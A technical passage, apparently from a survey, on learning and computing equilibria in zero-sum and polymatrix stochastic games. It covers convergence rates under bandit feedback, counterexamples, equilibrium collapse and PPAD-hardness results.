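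In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues analysed an optimistic gradient method for bandit feedback. Each player must keep the same strategy for many steps while collecting data, so the two players have to agree on a timetable. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothed best responses with value iteration and treats both players symmetrically. In 2023, Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng presented the first method with a guarantee for every round of a single continuous run.

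The best rate so far is from October 2026, when Zhang (2026) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that the equilibrium gap of the current strategies falls like t^(−1/4). The comparison below omits constants, logarithms and the size of the game.

| Work | Guarantee | Gap after t steps | Steps needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | End of the run, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
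| Chen and colleagues (2024) | End of the run, on average | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Every round, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)), for any ν > 0 | More than 512 times as many |
| Zhang (2026) | Every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

The best possible high-probability rate for matrix games is t^(−1/4). A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so no better exponent is possible in this setting.

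Zhang improves on earlier work by splitting the value estimate in two. The earlier single estimate both averaged out noise and defined the matrix games, so updating it slowly to keep the games steady also slowed the learning of values. Zhang's players keep a fast average z of the payoffs they observe in each state, and a slow guess w that defines the matrix games. They update w only after play has visited every state at least once since the last update, because otherwise the game in a rarely visited state could change many times between visits.

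Each update moves w towards z by at most βτ in any state, where β is a step size and τ is again a temperature. If the guess for a state is far from its target, the update brings it closer by βτ, while Shapley's contraction limits the target's own movement to γβτ. The net progress is at least (1 − γ)βτ, or a tenth of the step when γ = 0.9. Players lower the temperature as they learn, but more slowly when z and w are far apart. The step size β is proportional to τ⁴ once τ is small, so reaching a temperature τ takes about τ⁻⁴ updates of w. The gap is proportional to τ, which explains the rate of t^(−1/4).

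The rate can still be slow in practice. If the players have A and B actions, and play takes at most L steps on average to reach any state from any other, the bound on the gap is

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)),

apart from constants and logarithms. With two actions each, L = 9, γ = 0.9 and payments between 0 and 1, this formula falls below 10 only after about 260 million steps, and no gap in that game can exceed 10 anyway.

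### If the opponent follows another rule

The equilibrium results for fictitious play, decentralized Q-learning and Zhang's method all require both players to follow the given method. Zhang's result also requires them to start from the same estimates and use the same constants. Because the game is zero-sum, each player can work out the other's payoffs, so both then compute identical values without communicating.

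Learning may also converge when the players follow different rules. *Convergence Of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics In Zero-sum Stochastic Games* proves convergence when the players use different step sizes, or when only one of them knows the game, but requires irreducibility and a sufficiently small discount factor. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar show that fictitious play by players who know the game also tolerates departures from zero-sum. If the sum of the two players' payments is at most d in absolute value, the estimates end up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the correct ones, which is about 56d when γ = 0.8.

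If the opponent's strategy settles down, a player using one of these rules learns a best response to it. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues prove this for the player's average strategy, and Zhang for the current one. The rules don't protect a player against an opponent who never settles down. In repeated plays of the pennies game, an opponent who can predict fictitious play could show the other face every time, and the row player would earn 0 instead of 0.56. The algorithms in the previous section that keep regret against the value low do protect a single learner, but their guarantees cover total payoff, not convergence of the two players' current strategies.

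### If play stops visiting some states

Players can't correct their estimates for a state they no longer visit. In the pennies game with random stopping, optimal play by both players reaches the terminal state after 1.1 stages on average, so they can learn only if someone restarts the game.

A greedy learner can also get stuck when restarts are possible. Suppose the row player can take 0.6 and stop, or move on to a game of matching pennies that is worth 0.7 after discounting. If the learner's initial estimate for moving on is 0.5, fictitious play without exploration takes the 0.6 every time, so the learner never visits the second state and the estimate never changes. Random exploration, or high initial estimates like those of V-learning, would solve this but lose some payoff. Baudin and Laraki also give a version that updates every state at every step. It converges without any condition on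 visits, but it is a way to compute an equilibrium rather than a model of play, since real players are in only one state at a time.

The finite-rate results for bandit feedback in the table above require play to reach every state within L steps on average under every pair of stationary strategies. Littman's soccer game doesn't meet this condition, because the state never changes if both players always stand still. Decentralized Q-learning with a temperature that stays above zero needs only some sequence of actions leading from each state to every other, since players keep trying all their actions. But that result guarantees only an approximate equilibrium and has no convergence rate.

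### If there is no discounting

Every proof here uses γ < 1 to make errors in the values shrink. In the game with one state and all payoffs zero, the best-response rule with γ = 1 gives dv/dt = 0, so a wrong initial estimate is never corrected. The guarantees also weaken well before γ reaches 1. Under Zhang's bound, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with everything else unchanged multiplies the number of steps needed to guarantee the same gap by a billion. If the allowed gap grows in proportion to the largest possible discounted payoff, the factor is still 100,000.

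Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar cite an example with long-run average payoffs, two states and two actions per player in which a form of fictitious play need not converge to a stationary equilibrium. Fictitious play does converge when there is one state and two actions per player, under a suitable tie-breaking rule.

Leslie and colleagues avoid the problem when estimating values by raising the discount factor towards 1 during learning, even more slowly than the value estimates change. They prove that the estimates converge to the value of the undiscounted game. But this doesn't give the players good long-run strategies, because in games like the Big Match the optimal discounted strategies guarantee far less than that value.

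## Stochastic games with polymatrix payoffs

Shapley's theorem covers two players with opposite interests. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that a discounted stochastic game with more players or other payoffs still has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Zero-sum polymatrix payoffs make the problem easier, but not by as much as in games without states.

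### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

Fink's proof used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that uses Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a suitable set to itself has a fixed point.

Take any profile x of stationary strategies. Let Vᵢ(k) be player i's expected payoff from state k if everyone follows x, and let Qᵢ(k, a) be the payoff if i instead uses action a once and then returns to x. Write g(a) for the gain from a, which is Qᵢ(k, a) − Vᵢ(k) if that is positive and zero otherwise. The map shifts each player towards profitable actions:

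new xᵢ(k, a) = [xᵢ(k, a) + g(a)] / [1 + Σ_b g(b)].

At a fixed point, every gain is zero. Vᵢ(k) is an average of Qᵢ(k, a) over the actions that player i uses, so at least one of these actions has no gain. If some other action had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed one and the probability of the action with no gain would fall, which can't happen at a fixed point. So no player can gain by deviating once, and in a discounted game that rules out gains from longer deviations too.

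### A game in which value iteration never settles

Shapley's proof also gave a method for solving the game with one stage left, then with two, and so on. The same method finds equilibria of fixed-length games with other payoffs, but the strategies may never converge as the length grows. The following example is based on one by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can stay in the current state or switch to the other, and γ is 3/4. The entries give the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

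| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (player 1 chooses) | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2 (player 2 chooses) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium. If player 2 always stays, player 1 should switch, which is worth 9 instead of 4. If player 1 always switches, player 2 should switch too. If player 2 always switches, player 1 should stay, and if player 1 always stays, player 2 should stay as well. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 switches with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

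Working backwards from a last stage gives these choices.

| Stages left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | stay | switch | switch | stay | stay | stay | switch | switch | stay | stay |
| Player 2 | stay | stay | switch | switch | stay | stay | stay | switch | switch | stay |

The pattern repeats every five stages, however long the game is. Shapley's contraction argument fails because a tiny change in one player's values can cause a large change in another's. For example, with six stages left, staying is worth 3.97 to player 1 and switching 3.91, but player 2 gets 1.82 if player 1 stays and 5.57 if player 1 switches. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where choices that are nearly equal for one player are also nearly equal for the other.

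The players are also in equilibrium in the infinite game if they repeat the five-stage schedule forever. Their strategies are then Markov but not stationary.

### How hard stationary equilibria are to find

A stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is an ordinary game, so finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate one is in PPAD by bounding how much their map can magnify a small change in the strategies. The problem is therefore PPAD-complete.

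In ordinary games, players can avoid this difficulty by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. This doesn't help in stochastic games if the equilibrium has to be stationary. In a turn-based game only one player has a choice in each state, so a mediator has nothing to correlate, and every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In 2022, Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved that finding approximate stationary equilibria of turn-based games is PPAD-hard when there are many players, and Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that it is PPAD-hard even with two.

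*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a simpler proof for two players. The proof uses games that imitate logic circuits, with one state for each wire. A wire's value is the probability that a player chooses action 1 in its state. For a NOT gate with input u and output v, player 1 can either take a fixed reward in state v (action 1) or move to state u (action 0). In u, player 1 gets a reward if player 2 chooses action 1. If player 2 usually chooses action 1 in u, player 1 moves there from v, so v has the opposite value to u. The wires can form loops, and finding values consistent with every gate is PPAD-hard.

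This holds even if the players take turns, have at most two actions per state, and need only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than about 0.0006 by deviating. That figure is for γ = 1/2, payments between 0 and 1, and payoffs multiplied by 1 − γ. The result leaves open whether coarser approximations are easier to find.

Hansen and Nie also show that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is PPAD-complete, as is finding an approximate one. It follows that such a game has an equilibrium with rational probabilities if its data are rational. Their method first finds the players' values. In a state where player 1 chooses, player 2's value can be anything between the lowest and highest values that player 1's optimal actions give. A linear program then finds probabilities that produce the chosen values. With three players, the same probabilities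 must produce the right values for two other players at once.

In some three-player games, every equilibrium is irrational. In one example with γ = 1/2, the players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. A player who stops gets 1, the player before them gets about 66.6, and the player after them loses about 97.1. The only stationary equilibrium is for everyone to pass with an irrational probability of about 0.919, which involves √2. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number.

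### Polymatrix payoffs and one controller per state

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* combines the two extensions of the minimax theorem. In each state, the players' payoffs come from a zero-sum polymatrix game, and the network can differ between states. Each state has one controller, a player whose action alone determines the transition probabilities. Different states can have different controllers, so the model includes turn-based games.

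Equilibrium collapse holds in these games if the mediator is Markov, meaning that each draw depends only on the current state and stage. Let z be the mediator's rule, and let x̂ be the profile in which each player draws independently from their own marginal of z for that state and stage. Suppose player i opts out and uses action t in state k. As in an ordinary polymatrix game, their expected payoff at that stage depends only on the neighbours' marginals. The distribution of the next state depends only on t if i is the controller, and otherwise only on the controller's marginal. So i faces the same one-player decision problem whether the others follow z or x̂.

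Let wᵢ be the most that i can earn in this problem. If nobody can gain more than ε by opting out, wᵢ is at most Vᵢ(z) + ε. The payments sum to zero in every state, so the total payoffs Vᵢ(z) also sum to zero, and so do the payoffs Vᵢ(x̂). Therefore

gap(x̂) = Σᵢ [wᵢ − Vᵢ(x̂)] = Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ nε,

the same bound as in a game with one state.

The paper's proof uses a program like the one for polymatrix games. This one multiplies strategies by the values of later states, so it isn't linear and linear programming duality doesn't apply. But the marginals still attain the program's minimum, which is zero.

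With only two players, the condition on controllers is unnecessary, because a player who opts out faces a single opponent, whose marginal determines both the payments and the transitions.

The theorem therefore lets players who do not initially know the game find an approximate equilibrium. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's algorithm learns an approximate Markov coarse correlated equilibrium from a polynomial number of samples. If each player then plays their own marginal of it, their strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game from its given starting state.

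### Why the mediator must have no memory

The chain in which B must show the same face to A and C illustrates a problem that can arise when play depends on the past. Suppose the three players repeat this game four times without discounting. In the first round, B and C both show tails, and B wins a penny from each of A and C. C shows heads in every later round. If C showed tails in the first round, B shows tails from then on, and C wins a penny each time. Otherwise, B tosses a fair coin each round, and C wins nothing on average.

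This is a Nash equilibrium. C earns −1 + 3 = 2 by cooperating, and would earn only 1 by showing heads from the start. B is indifferent in the last three rounds, so B is willing to carry out both the reward and the punishment.

Now suppose the players keep only the actions they use in each round. B shows tails four times, and C shows tails once and then heads. C can gain 2 pennies by showing heads in the first round, because B no longer reacts. The resulting Markov strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though the game has only one state and no player controls the transitions.

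This matters for learning because some no-regret methods for stochastic games produce coarse correlated equilibria with memory. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* asks whether collapse extends to these equilibria. The chain shows that collapse can fail if players keep only their marginals for each state and stage.

### Two controllers can break the collapse

The paper also gives a counterexample with two controllers in the same state. Players 1 and 2 can each take 1/20 or pass. If both take at the first stage, the game moves to a penalty state in which each of them loses 1/2. Otherwise, both can take or pass once more. Player 3 makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. (The paper's verbal description swaps the transitions, but its calculations follow these rules.)

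At each stage, a mediator picks one of the two players at random to take and tells the other to pass. The players never reach the penalty state, and each earns 1/40 per stage, or 1/20 in total. A player who opts out faces an opponent who takes half the time, and earns the following.

| First stage | Second stage | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | −7/40 |
| Take | Pass | −1/5 |
| Pass | Take | 1/20 |
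| Pass | Pass | 0 |

Nothing beats the mediator's 1/20, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if the players toss separate coins, they both take at the first stage a quarter of the time. Each then earns

1/40 − 1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · 1/40 = −13/160.

A player who passes and then takes would still earn 1/20, so each can gain 21/160 by deviating. Player 3 gains what the two players together lose by using separate coins, since player 3's future payoff depends on their joint action. The bystander in the game of the two friends was in the same position.

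The paper leaves open whether another method could find equilibria efficiently when a state has several controllers. In general, finding them is PPAD-hard, even with three players and two stages, because such a game can encode any two-player game with payoff tables C and D. At the first stage, player 1 chooses a row i and player 2 chooses a column j, and nobody receives anything. The game then moves to state (i, j), where player 3 pays Cᵢⱼ to player 1 and Dᵢⱼ to player 2. The payments in every state are pairwise and sum to zero, but the first-stage equilibria are exactly those of the original game.

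### Controllers whose influences add

Several controllers are harmless if their influences on the next state simply add up. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* identifies exactly when this works. It starts from the matrix games in Shapley's proof and requires the corresponding many-player games to be polymatrix for every possible guess of the states' values. With more than two players, this is true exactly when the payments are pairwise and the transition probabilities have the form

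p(l | k, a) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(l | k, aᵢ),

where the sum runs over the controllers. Everyone cares about the next state, so each controller must be a neighbour of every other player.

This means that chance picks one of the controllers, with probabilities that may depend on the state but not on anyone's actions, and the chosen player's action then determines the transition. In one of the paper's simulated games, the probabilities are 1/3 for one controller and 2/3 for another.

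For two controllers with actions a or a′ and b or b′, the condition is

p(l | a, b) + p(l | a′, b′) = p(l | a, b′) + p(l | a′, b).

The total payoff on an edge must satisfy the same condition in a zero-sum polymatrix game. The counterexample violates this condition because the probabilities of reaching the penalty state are 1 and 0 on the left and 0 and 0 on the right.

The paper describes a fashion game in which each player wears light or dark colours. Conformists earn a point for each neighbour they match, and rebels earn one for each neighbour they differ from. The state is the current trend, which shifts at each stage according to the choice of one randomly picked influencer. If conformists are connected only to rebels, the points from neighbours have a constant sum. The paper claims this for the full payoffs, but conformists also get a bonus for following the trend and rebels for defying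 it, and the total of these bonuses can vary. Adding a bystander who pays the bonuses would make the game zero-sum, since each bonus depends on only one player's choice.

Equilibrium collapse holds for this wider class too. The paper proves that if nobody can gain more than ε by opting out from any state, nobody can gain more than

(n + 1)ε/(1 − γ)

against the marginals. The argument in the previous subsections gives a better bound. Adding up the controllers' influences again uses only their marginals, so a player who opts out faces the same decision problem as before, and the equilibrium gap is at most nε. With three players and γ = 0.99, that is 3ε instead of 400ε.

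### Schedules are easier to find than stationary strategies

Because of the collapse, finding a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is enough to find a Nash equilibrium. But stationary equilibria of either kind remain hard to find.

Adding a bystander can turn the game in which two players stay or switch into a zero-sum polymatrix game. When player 1 switches, the bystander pays 3 pennies to player 1, who passes them on to player 2. When player 2 stays, the bystander pays 4 pennies to player 2, who passes 3 of them on to player 1. Adding a bystander didn't work for the two friends because the total depended on both their choices. Here only one player chooses at a time, so every payment is pairwise.

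The same construction turns any two-player turn-based game into a zero-sum game on a triangle. With two bystanders, one for each active player, the payments form a path of four players. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* uses these constructions to prove that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when γ = 1/2 and the equilibrium only has to be approximate to within some fixed constant. The path describes only the payments, since both active players still influence the state and therefore everyone's future payoffs.

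If strategies need not be stationary, players can work backwards from a last stage. Suppose they know what each player will earn starting from each state at the next stage, and that these values sum to zero. The game at the current stage is then a zero-sum polymatrix game, and a linear program finds an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria with different payoffs, the players can use any one of them. The resulting values again sum to zero, so the players can repeat the calculation for the previous stage.

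In an infinite discounted game, the players need to plan only finitely many stages to reach an approximate equilibrium. If every player's payment at each stage lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the payments after stage 917 add or subtract at most 0.01 from anyone's total discounted payoff. The players can therefore plan the first 917 stages and do anything afterwards, and nobody can gain more than 0.02 by deviating. This requires a list of 917 strategies for each state, and all players must know the current stage.

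The schedule is easier to find than a stationary equilibrium because its strategies can change from stage to stage. Each linear program takes the next stage's values as given. In a stationary equilibrium, the values the programs produce must equal the values they take as input, and with more than two players there is no contraction to make the two converge.

The players can also replace each linear program with a learning algorithm. The errors from the stages add up, so solving ten stages to within 0.01 gives an equilibrium to within 0.1. The paper compares how the number of rounds grows with the accuracy ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game.

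| Learning rule at each stage | Strategy used | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any standard no-regret algorithm | Average | 1/ε² |
| Optimistic updates with nearly constant regret | Average | 1/ε |
| Optimistic Hedge with an entropy bonus | Current | 1/ε |
| Hedge with an entropy bonus | Current | 1/ε⁴ |

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* had conjectured that a rate of 1/ε was possible. The fourth rule is new, but its bound also grows with the ninth power of the number of stages, a factor of a billion for a ten-stage game.

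### Networks shaped like a star

A connected network that contains neither a triangle nor a path of four players is a star. If the central player of a star controls all the transitions, Shapley's method still works, so stationary equilibria are easy to find.

We can move payoffs between edges so that every edge is zero-sum, apart from constants. An outer player can't affect the next state, so, as in a star without states, their best response is to minimise the centre's payoff on their shared edge. The outer players together act like a single opponent of the centre. If v is a guess of the centre's values, the Shapley operator becomes

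(Tv)(k) = maxₓ [Σⱼ minₜ u_cj(k, x, t) + γ Σₗ q(l | k, x) v(l)],

where c is the centre, x is the centre's mixed strategy, and t is an action of outer player j. This is a contraction for the same reason as with two players. The centre therefore has a unique value in each state, although the outer players' payoffs can still vary between equilibria, as in the chain.

In fictitious play on these stars, beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium if play visits every state infinitely often, as in the two-player version. The centre player keeps a separate value estimate for each edge and divides the expected future value equally among the edges.

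*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* tested this with three players, two states, two actions per player and γ = 0.99. The three players' value estimates should sum to zero in each state, and the sums approached zero over 268 million steps. This shows that the estimates became consistent with each other, but not that the strategies were right. In equilibrium, the centre plays each action with probability 1/2 in both states and has a value of 450. With the step sizes used, more than 1 percent of any initial error in the value estimates would remain after the run.

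The paper leaves open whether fictitious play converges on other networks. The hardness result doesn't settle this, because it limits how fast an algorithm can find a stationary equilibrium in general, not whether a learning process can eventually reach one. But a proof of convergence would have to work without the contraction. If another network had an operator that shrinks distances by a fixed factor and takes polynomial time to apply, repeating it would quickly find approximate stationary equilibria. On the networks covered by the hardness theorem, this would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.
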